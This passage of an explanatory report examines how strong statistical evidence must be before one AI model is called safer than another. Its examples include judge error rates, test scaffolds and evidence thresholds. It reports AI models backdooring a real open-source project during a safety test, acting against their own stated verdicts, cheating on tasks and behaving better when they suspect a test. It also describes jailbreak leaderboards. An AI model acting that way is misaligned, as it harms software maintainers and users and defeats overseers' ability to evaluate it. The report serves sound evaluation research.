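for B. One mistake in every 50 harmless outputs is enough to produce the whole result of the invented test.

Judges can disagree by much more than that. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to grade one attack on 150 combinations of request and AI model, and got success rates of 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%. The judge that gave 96.0% counted any output without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The researchers read 50 of the outputs and found that 31 translated the request back into English without answering it. They do not say which judge was most accurate overall, because that would take human labels for each output.

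### Explanations that predict the same result

The tester therefore has two explanations for B's 15 flagged outputs. B may be less safe, with a harm rate of 2.98%, or its harm rate may be 1% and the judge may be wrongly flagging some of its harmless outputs. Both explanations give each of B's outputs a 2.98% chance of being flagged, so every possible count of flags is equally probable under either. The likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, however many prompts the tester runs.

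The Bayes factor of 24 for "B is worse" over equality is evidence both that B is worse and that the judge misreads B, because it compares the result only with what would happen if the harm rates were equal and the judge treated both models alike. The table assumes that the result favours both explanations over that case by the same factor, and shows how the result changes the beliefs of a reader who starts with a 10% suspicion that the judge misreads B.

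| Explanation | Before the test | After a factor of 24 | After a factor of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally safe, judge treats both alike | 45% | 3% | Almost 0% |
| B is less safe, judge treats both alike | 45% | 79% | 82% |
| Equally safe, judge misreads B | 10% | 18% | 18% |

Evidence against the first explanation, however strong, cannot raise this reader's belief that B is less safe above 82%, because it leaves the odds between the second and third explanations unchanged at 4.5 to 1.

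The warehouse clerk would face the same difficulty if the test socket were broken. Every bulb would look faulty, so two failures would be certain. That makes them about 11 times as likely as they would be with a working socket and a crate from North, and 100 times as likely as with a working socket and a crate from South. A clerk who compares only the factories will never notice that the socket could be the cause. A grade for statistical evidence is therefore only as good as the list of explanations that the tester compared, and calculating a Bayes factor, an interval or a p-value does not reveal that the list is too short.

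A different kind of evidence can distinguish between the explanations, and sometimes it takes little work to collect. If the judge misreads B, only about a third of the outputs it flagged are harmful, whereas all of them are if B is less safe and the judge is right. A careful reviewer could read five of B's flagged outputs, chosen at random, without seeing the model's name. If the reviewer confirmed that all five were harmful, the result would favour "B is less safe" by a factor of about 235, far more than the original 500 prompts could.

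Missed harm is harder to rule out. A's harm rate might also be 3% if the judge catches only a third of its harmful outputs. About 10 harmful outputs would remain among the 495 that the judge passed, and a reviewer who read 100 of those 495 at random would have a 10% chance of finding none.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the judge's accuracy separately for each AI model and correct the scores if the error rates differ. Rearranging the formula gives

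harm rate = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

But the error rates are also estimates. If reviewers checked 200 harmless outputs from B and found that the judge flagged 4, the judge's false positive rate on B's outputs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%. B's corrected harm rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 2.2%, even before the tester allows for chance in the original 500 prompts.

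### Changing the test and keeping the AI models

Several studies from 2026 measured how much safety scores change when researchers change only the test. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six AI models four tests, covering social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap an AI model and organise its work. Gringras scored 60,112 answers and decided in advance to treat scores within two percentage points of each other as equivalent.

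Two of the scaffolds lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 points each, which is within that margin. The third, which splits a question into parts and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1. Gringras links this drop to the format of the questions. The scaffold usually removed the multiple-choice options when it passed a question on, then had to turn free-form answers back into choices.

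Answer format also affected scores without that scaffold. On otherwise identical questions, AI models scored 4.8 points higher for bias and 19.6 points higher for sycophancy when they answered in their own words instead of choosing an option. An AI judge scored the free-form answers, while a program extracted the multiple-choice ones, so these gaps reflect the scoring method as well as the answer format and may not involve any change in how safe the models are.

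The combined scores do not show larger changes in individual models. On the same sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change for the two models is one point, which is within the equivalence margin, but the gap between them shifted by 35.6 points.

Gringras also estimated how reliably a single overall score would distinguish the six models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to show that overall scores are useless, but it supports the recommendation not to base a release decision on one. The study did not test dangerous capabilities or deliberate misuse. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and therefore asks for an independent replication.

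In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an AI model that recognises an unsafe action also avoids it. They wrote 300 pairs of situations that differ in one fact, such as whether a policy permits or forbids a particular upload. They measured how much that fact changed the responses of six AI models, first when they asked the model to judge the action and then when it chose its own next step. The table gives this change in percentage points.

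| AI model | Verdict on the action | Choice of next step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 10.8 |

GLM ranks third on verdicts and last on choices. Across the unsafe situations, its verdict was to block the action 59.4% of the time, but when given the choice, it took the action 98.3% of the time.

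Chen and colleagues also split the results by four kinds of safety fact, such as whether the user had authorisation, which gave 24 combinations of model and fact. They ranked these combinations by verdicts and by results on an intermediate task, in which the model could only take the proposed action or stop. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.817, and 18.5% of pairs were in a different order. Between verdicts and free choices, the rank correlation fell to 0.470 and the share of pairs in a different order rose to 32.6%. The researchers recorded only the first step after each situation, so a model that began an unsafe action might still have stopped later. Even so, ranking AI agents by asking them what is safe measures something different from how they act.

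### Checking a test that has no answer key

Many buyers need to compare AI models in a language or sector for which nobody has built a labelled safety test. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, propose a way to check whether the scores in such a comparison reflect the AI models at all. In their set-up, one AI model (the auditor) questions the model under test, and another (the judge) grades the conversation. The method requires three things:

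1. The scores separate a safety-trained AI model from a copy of the same model that researchers have altered so that it no longer refuses.
2. The choice of model under test explains more of the variation in scores than the choice of auditor or judge.
3. The scores settle down when the tester repeats the test.

The test used eight Norwegian scenarios. With reliable auditors and judges, a randomly chosen run of the safety-trained version scored above a run of the altered version with a probability between 0.89 and 1.00, depending on the combination of auditor and judge. Each factor's share of the variation, after accounting for the other two, was about 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. On a scale of 0 to 100, a single run of a safety-trained model was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run score, but an average of nine runs was within 0.9 points.

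The first requirement resembles the positive controls that Kaur recommends for attack campaigns. It would expose a test that measures nothing relevant to safety, but not necessarily a judge that misreads B. The tested models, auditors and judges in these checks all came from the Qwen3.5 family, so a judge that was unfair to another developer's models could have passed. Removing a model's refusals also makes a much larger difference than most buyers will find between two commercial products. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not show that the score reflects safety in real use. When they compared Borealis and Gemma 3 for use by a Norwegian public agency, which model was safer depended on the category of scenario and the measure of risk.

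### AI models that suspect a test

Even with a perfect judge and identical prompts, the comparison could mislead if one AI model is better at recognising tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports 17 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol across 122 runs. The article warns against treating these counts as rates, because AISI had not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions, and because one Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions.

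AISI then replayed the incident with simulated tools. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary of Mythos 5's work from just before the attack to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person, then let the model continue from there. With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but even with all 16 edits it still attacked in every run. Five other AI models also often attacked in situations where they said this would harm real people, which is the same gap between verdicts and actions that Chen and colleagues measured.

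Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not attack in the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have improved partly because it reasons more often that testers might be assessing its alignment, and AI models that voice this suspicion generally don't attack. The more recent Anthropic models also showed more awareness of being tested in 100 other simulated scenarios that the researchers built. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the comparison.

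Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other AI models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

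A hypothetical example shows how much suspicion of being tested could affect the scores. An older AI model suspects a test in 10% of runs and a newer one in 80%. Each attacks in half of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, and never attacks when it does. The older model therefore attacks in 45% of all runs and the newer one in 10%, which would look like strong evidence that the newer model is safer. But in real use, where neither had reason to suspect a test, both would attack half the time.

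In this example, a tester can remove the effect by comparing only the runs in which the AI model didn't say it suspected a test, because both models attack in half of those runs. In other cases, a model may suspect a test without saying so, and the newer model's suspicions may arise mostly in scenarios where it would otherwise be likely to attack. The remaining runs would then make the newer model look safer than it is.

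A better approach is to make the test more realistic and see whether the difference remains. As the signs of a test disappear, the newer model's attack rate should stay low if it behaves well because of its training, and rise if it behaves well because it recognises tests. The added realism must not also give a well-trained model more reason not to attack, as telling it that its target is a real person would. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a more suitable setting, which the AI models under test could not reliably tell from real deployment data. If a newer model still did better there, test recognition would be an unlikely explanation.

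Suspecting a test can also make an AI model behave worse. During the real incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise, and in the replays it often gave invalid reasons for thinking so. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may explain it.

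Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5 reports that the model behaved in a more aligned way than other developers' models, but also that it showed significant rates of awareness that it was being tested. Unless the other models were equally aware, the ranking might not hold in real use.

### What a flawed measure can still show

Defenders of imperfect tests can reply that a ranking requires much less than an accurate measurement. If the judge has the same error rates on both AI models, the formula for the expected score gives

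expected difference in scores = (TPR − FPR) × difference in harm rates.

A judge that catches 80% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones shrinks a 2-point gap between two models to 1.4 points, but it cannot reverse their order. A judge could reverse the order only if it flagged harmless outputs at a higher rate than harmful ones.

Even if the error rates differ, a tester who can put limits on them may be able to defend the ranking. A's harm rate is highest if the judge missed as many of its harmful outputs as the limits allow and wrongly flagged none. B's is lowest if the judge caught every harmful output and wrongly flagged as many harmless ones as the limits allow:

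highest rate for A = A's score / lowest TPR

lowest rate for B = (B's score − highest FPR) / (1 − highest FPR).

In the invented test, if the judge catches at least 80% of harmful outputs, A's true rate is at most 1.25%. B's true rate is then higher than A's as long as the judge wrongly flags fewer than about 1.8% of B's harmless outputs. That is a demanding requirement, and the calculation ignores chance. In Anthropic's sandbox test, Mythos 5.2 scored 3.1% and Mythos 5.1 scored 21%. By the same calculation, Mythos 5.2 would still have the lower true rate with a false positive rate of up to about 18%.

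The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues made a similar argument about smoking and lung cancer in 1959. They argued that if a hidden trait explained why smokers had nine times the risk, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Testers can calculate a similar minimum for the effect of suspicion. Anyone who attributes the gap between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 to suspicion alone has to argue that suspicion stopped Mythos 5.2 in about 85% of the scenarios where the model would otherwise have used outside credentials or files.

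Recent results give this reply some support. The three judges that Nguyen and colleagues used disagreed widely about individual attacks, but averaging each judge's results over all eight attacks puts the three AI models in the same order.

| Average attack success rate | Llama 2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that looks for refusal phrases | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Judge trained on human preferences | 15% | 18% | 28% |
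| AI judge with written criteria | 10% | 23% | 47% |

Gautam and colleagues likewise found that reliable judges differed on absolute scores but mostly agreed on which AI model did better. Chen and colleagues compared six models, which form 15 pairs. In eight pairs, the two models differed by more than 10 points on verdicts, and all eight pairs kept their order when the models chose their own next step. In the other seven, the two models were within 6 points of each other on verdicts, and four of those pairs swapped order.

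However, limiting the judge's errors does not limit how much scores move when the test itself changes. Gautam and colleagues found that replacing the auditor, unlike replacing the judge, could substantially change the comparison between AI models. The attacks that Maple and colleagues ran reversed a 29-point gap between two models, and the scaffold that Gringras tested shifted the gap between two others by more than 35 points. A buyer who plans to use an AI model inside such a scaffold would learn more from a small comparison in that scaffold than from a much larger one without it.

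## How high the bar should be, and what is asked for now

A buyer who has run the right comparison still has to decide whether the result is strong enough to act on. The buyer could apply one fixed threshold to every claim, such as a p-value below 0.05 or a Bayes factor above 10, or set the bar according to how serious a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued for the second approach in 1953, pointing out that we want to be much surer that a medicine contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

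### A threshold based on the cost of mistakes

Suppose someone must either accept the claim "A is safer" and act on it, or reject it and carry on as before. Let *p* be the posterior probability that A is safer, C₁ the cost of accepting the claim if it is false, and C₂ the cost of rejecting it if it is true. If correct decisions cost nothing, the rule follows in four steps:

1. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C₁.
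2. Rejecting is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C₂.
3. Accepting is therefore cheaper if (1 − *p*) × C₁ < *p* × C₂.
4. Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × C₂ gives *p*/(1 − *p*) > C₁/C₂.

The left side is the posterior odds that A is safer, and the right side is the cost ratio. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds times the Bayes factor, the test must give a Bayes factor greater than the cost ratio divided by the prior odds.

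In the invented test, the one-sided paired Bayes factor was 24. The table applies the rule to that result.

| Prior odds that A is safer | Cost ratio | Bayes factor needed | Posterior odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 10 | 10 | 24 to 1 | Accept |
| 1 to 1 | 100 | 100 | 24 to 1 | Reject |
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 100 | 2.4 to 1 | Reject |
| 1 to 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.4 to 1 | Reject |

This evidence counts as "strong" on three of the four verbal scales, but it justifies accepting the claim in only one of the four cases. The factor of 24 compares "A is safer" with exact equality. Comparing it instead with an equal weighting of exact equality and "A is less safe" would raise the factor to about 44, but would not change any of the four decisions.

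The bar can also be very low. A company choosing its first AI model, when A and B have the same price, loses about as much by wrongly choosing A as by wrongly choosing B. If the losses are equal and the prior odds are even, any Bayes factor above 1 is a reason to choose A.

This rule simplifies by treating every false claim as equally costly. If A and B are equally safe, a buyer who switches to A wastes only the cost of switching. A buyer can instead use the estimated size of the difference, which requires no separate threshold for the probability that A is safer. The posterior average for the invented test was about 2 percentage points, so a buyer who sends a million similar requests a year would expect about 20,000 fewer harmful outputs from A. If each one costs 50 cents to put right, switching is worthwhile as long as it costs less than $10,000 a year.

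The rule also shows when more data of the same kind cannot help. A reader who starts with a 10% suspicion that the judge misreads B can never get past odds of 4.5 to 1 using outputs scored by that judge. If wrongly accepting the claim is 10 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the odds must exceed 10 to 1, so no number of extra prompts would justify accepting it.

### The case for a fixed public standard

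The people applying the rule have to choose the costs and the prior odds, and they will disagree about both. A developer loses money if it wrongly holds back a safer AI model, while other people bear much of the harm if it wrongly releases a less safe one. Suppose the developer therefore uses a cost ratio of 1 and starts with odds of 10 to 1 that its new model is safer. It needs a Bayes factor of only 0.1, so it would accept the claim even if a test favoured the opposite conclusion by a factor of 9. A regulator with even prior odds and a cost ratio of 100 would need a Bayes factor of 100. The two requirements differ by a factor of 1,000, although both parties apply the rule correctly.

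A fixed standard prevents developers from choosing assumptions that favour their own products. With one, testers also know in advance how large a test to run, and readers can compare claims from different companies. Kaur's claims ladder for clean results is one such standard, because it ties the wording of a claim to the number of trials.

A fixed standard will be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. It also depends on a judgment about how much worse a false claim is than a missed one. The psychologist Jacob Cohen recommended 80% power for tests at the 5% level because he thought a false claim was about four times as serious as a missed one. That ratio may be reasonable in psychology, but there is no reason to expect it to suit both a recipe assistant and a system that answers questions about pathogens.

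The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. A laboratory that tests a batch of polio vaccine may not know whether it is for children or animals, so it should report a probability and let the users decide. This is good advice for a published comparison of two AI models, which many buyers will read for different purposes. It doesn't help a regulator who has to grant or refuse an exemption. The consequences of that decision are much the same each time, so a bar fixed in advance makes more sense.

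### Fixed bars in physics and medicine

Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only if the signal is at least five standard deviations above what they would expect without it. Chance alone would produce such a signal about once in 3.5 million experiments. They set the bar this high partly because they search for signals in many places, and partly because undetected errors in equipment and analysis have produced many false alarms at three or four standard deviations.

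Even so, some physicists would vary the bar, in effect adjusting for how likely a claim was before the experiment. In 2013 Louis Lyons suggested three standard deviations for a rare particle decay that theory already predicted, and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light.

Many safety tests could meet a five-sigma bar. If the failure rates in the invented test stayed the same, about 1,700 paired prompts would be enough. Distinguishing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would take about 150,000 prompts per model.

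Drug regulation in the United States relies more on judgement. Since 1962, the law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which means adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that it does. The law sets no p-value threshold, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally looked for two trials, each significant at the two-sided 5% level. An ineffective drug would pass both by chance about once in 1,600 attempts. Since 1997, the law has also let the agency accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

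The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials keeps some of this flexibility. A company can define success as a posterior probability above a chosen threshold. It can set the threshold to keep the false positive rate at the usual level, or justify it in another way that the agency accepts. The company and the agency discuss the prior and the threshold before the trial begins, which is the important point for AI testing.

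Regulators can also set numerical limits for a claim of similar safety. In 2008, the FDA told makers of diabetes drugs to compare the rate of heart attacks and other cardiovascular events in patients taking the drug with the rate in a control group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates had to be below 1.8. If it was not below 1.3, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval. To have a 90% chance of meeting the limit of 1.3, a drug that adds no risk needs a trial with about 610 events across both groups. Two AI models that both have a harm rate of 1% would need about 30,000 prompts each to produce that many harmful responses in total.

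### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out when a developer may treat one AI model as "similarly safe or safer" than another with regard to a "systemic" risk, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The conditions are in Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security chapter. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups behind that chapter. The European Commission released the code in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

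The developer first needs a safe reference model. This must either have been on the market before the chapter came out or have passed the chapter's full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about how it works, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. An older AI model can therefore serve as the reference without having gone through the assessment. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

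1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant light-weight benchmarks, its scores are "all" at or below those of the reference model, give or take "a negligible margin of error".
3. The developer knows of no difference between the two that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

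Lower scores count as safer because the benchmarks are mainly meant to measure dangerous capabilities. The appendix lets developers disregard small increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. A new AI model that knows much more about pathogens but refuses dangerous requests more reliably would probably not qualify, although many people would call it safer.

A developer whose model qualifies does not have to arrange an independent external evaluation before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates that the chapter requires for a company's most capable models. It must still assess the risks itself and explain to the EU's AI Office how the model meets the criteria.

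The exemptions remove some of the main ways outsiders could discover that the claim was wrong, so the loss-based rule calls for a high bar. If the AI Office wrongly accepts a claim, a dangerous AI model may reach the market without an outside evaluation, which is worse than wrongly rejecting a claim and making the developer pay for an evaluation it didn't need.

However, the chapter does not specify how strong the evidence must be. It gives no posterior probability, significance level, statistical power, sample size or numerical margin to aim for. Its glossary mentions "large enough sample sizes" and measuring statistical significance and power, but only as examples of how a developer might show that an evaluation is sound.

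"A negligible margin of error" could refer to statistical error or to the true difference between two AI models. If it refers to statistical error, a small test makes the condition easier to meet. With 100 questions and scores near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the models is about 14 percentage points, so a developer could claim that a model scoring 13 points higher was within that margin. If the true difference must be negligible, the developer needs a non-inferiority test. With a margin of one point, that would take about 31,000 questions per model for 80% power, far more than most light-weight benchmarks contain.

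The strict reading fits the text better. The appendix tells developers to allow for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which would make little sense if uncertainty counted in their favour. But the word "all" then creates a problem, because if two identical AI models are run on ten independent benchmarks, chance alone will put the new one ahead on at least one of them 99.9% of the time. To be workable, the rule would need to state a margin and a confidence level for each benchmark.

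The evaluation organisation METR (2025) includes a section on similarly safe or safer models in its template for company safety frameworks, so the wording may spread beyond the code. If developers fill in the missing numbers themselves, the standard will differ between companies.

### Comparisons that give no overall ranking

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI published its findings that August and described the exercise as the first of its kind. Testing by a competitor avoids having developers grade their own products, but the competitor also has an interest in the result.

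Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often. It describes Anthropic's Claude models as more cautious but often sycophantic. These are rankings on separate behaviours, and the article gives no counts, intervals or margins. The companies tested the models through special access with relaxed filters, and both said the tests did not accurately reflect behaviour in commercial products.

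The only figure in Techzine's summary shows why an overall ranking would be hard to defend. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of uncertain questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made up more facts. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, model A refuses 70 and gets 10 of the other 30 wrong, while model B refuses 5 and gets 30 of the other 95 wrong. Model A gives false answers to 10% of the questions and model B to 30%. But 33% of model A's answers are false, compared with 32% of model B's. Which model looks more truthful depends on whether false answers are counted as a share of all questions or only of those answered.

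### Large gaps and ties

In July 2026, the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison that reports much more of what a reader needs. The researchers tested how easily attackers could get past the safeguards of leading AI models. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced attacker put together another 500. They counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biological or cyber threats.

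Each trial is therefore an attack, not a prompt. The table gives the number of universal jailbreaks found and, for the random attacks, 95% intervals calculated with the Wilson method, which the researchers also used.

| AI model | Out of 1,000 random attacks | 95% interval | Out of 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 5.0% to 8.0% | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.1% to 2.8% | 231 |
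| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 |

These intervals treat the attacks as independent, but all the attacks build on the same 23 core strategies. If results for attacks that share a strategy had a correlation of 0.1, the p-value for the difference between Grok and Gemini on the random attacks would rise from less than one in a million to about 0.03. The expert attacks are stronger evidence for the ranking. With the same correlation, the gap between 385 and 231 would still be more than five standard errors, and the gap between 231 and zero is larger.

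The results do not establish whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to jailbreak. Testing found no universal jailbreaks for either model, but the 75% threshold could hide a difference between them, because an attack that works on 70% of requests counts the same as one that never works. The results also do not establish that either model is secure. Timm and colleagues estimate that their techniques allow more than 100 million different attacks. Finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 of these is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, or about 300,000 universal jailbreaks in total.

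FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), converts the results into the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak with its tools: $58 for Grok 4.5, under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,000 for the other two models. The last figure is a lower bound because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for those two, so it does not show that they would cost an attacker the same.

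The leaderboard does not define the smallest difference that matters, but it comes with a fixed bar that does not depend on comparing models. Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, no known or easily discovered attack of the types tested should reliably get dangerous help from an AI model. FAR.AI says that failing it shows a lack of up-to-date security, but that passing does not make a model secure. It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. A clear failure is enough to rule out a supplier, even if the test cannot be used to choose between two that passed.

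### When one scenario could decide the ranking

Gray Swan's cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 come from only 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar. Gray Swan must have run each scenario several times, since one instance of cheating in 25 runs would be 4%. But neither TechRadar nor iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the number of runs, an interval or a margin.

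Even a large number of runs would not settle which AI model is safer. With 1,000 independent runs per model, the p-value for the difference would be about two in a million. But Fable 5.2's rate of about 4% could come from always cheating in one of the 25 scenarios and almost never in the others. The ranking would then depend on whether Gray Swan happened to include that scenario.

The published rates limit how few scenarios could account for a difference between two models. Their cheating rates can differ by at most 100 percentage points in any one scenario, which adds at most 4 points to the overall gap if all 25 scenarios count equally. The table gives the smallest number of scenarios that could produce each gap, based on this limit.

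| Lower rate | Higher rate | Gap in points | Fewest scenarios that could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Claude Fable 5.2, 4.1% | 3.3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.7, 50.9% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% | 11.9 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 4.1% | Grok 4.7, 50.9% | 46.8 | 12 |

A sign-flipping test on scenarios needs at least six that differ in the same direction to give a two-sided p-value below 0.05. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 is too large to come from fewer than 12 scenarios, so the rates alone support that ranking on these tasks. The rates do not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than Fable 5.2 or whether Grok 4.7 cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but results for each scenario might.

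IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes another test of cheating, CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5, which came sixth on Gray Swan's benchmark, comes first on CheatBench with a cheating rate of 11%, ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Grok and Gemini do badly on both tests, with CheatBench rates of 78% and 75%. The large gaps between developers mostly appear on both tests, but the order of the top models differs.

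A small gap may still matter to a buyer if it is real. Gray Swan points out that agents get many chances to cheat each day. At 100 chances a day, rates of 0.8% and 4.1% would mean about one dishonest action a day from one agent and four from the other. A buyer who can switch easily could reasonably choose GPT-6.2 Astra on this evidence, even though the evidence would not justify a public claim that the model is more honest.

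Reporting the number of runs lets readers do some checks themselves. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK's AISI gave each AI model 475 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of them, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. These rates correspond to 43, 54, 60 and 67 runs. If the runs are independent, the difference between the highest and lowest rates has a p-value of about 0.015, which rises to 0.09 after a Bonferroni correction for the six possible pairs. After this correction, no difference between any two of the four models is significant at the 5% level, though this does not show that they cheat equally often.

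### New AI models and their predecessors

Developers usually compare a new AI model with the one it replaces. FAR.AI objects in its announcement that this shows whether the model has improved but not whether it is secure. Whether a model has improved can also depend on the type of harm. Timm and colleagues found that the number of expert attacks that worked as universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten for Grok 4.3 to zero for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the numbers for Grok 4.5 were similar or higher, and the random attacks produced more universal jailbreaks overall for the newer model.

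The fall in biology may also overstate the improvement. The automated judge missed about a third of the successful answers in that area, so an attack that worked every time would typically score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count. Even a very effective attack would need some luck to reach the threshold, so a modest improvement in the safeguards could have removed all ten.

Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 are much stronger statistically. In the sandbox test, which had more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.2's rate was 3.1%, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. If the scenarios are independent, the gap is about 17 standard errors. If they were only as informative as 150 independent ones, the gap would still roughly meet the physicists' five-sigma bar. The gap is also larger than any margin a buyer is likely to choose.

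Whether Mythos 5.2 is safer than Mythos 5.1 in real use therefore depends much less on the statistical bar than on whether its greater suspicion of being tested explains the improvement. A buyer with a high cost ratio needs evidence on that point, and another 1,800 scenarios in the same sandbox would not provide it.
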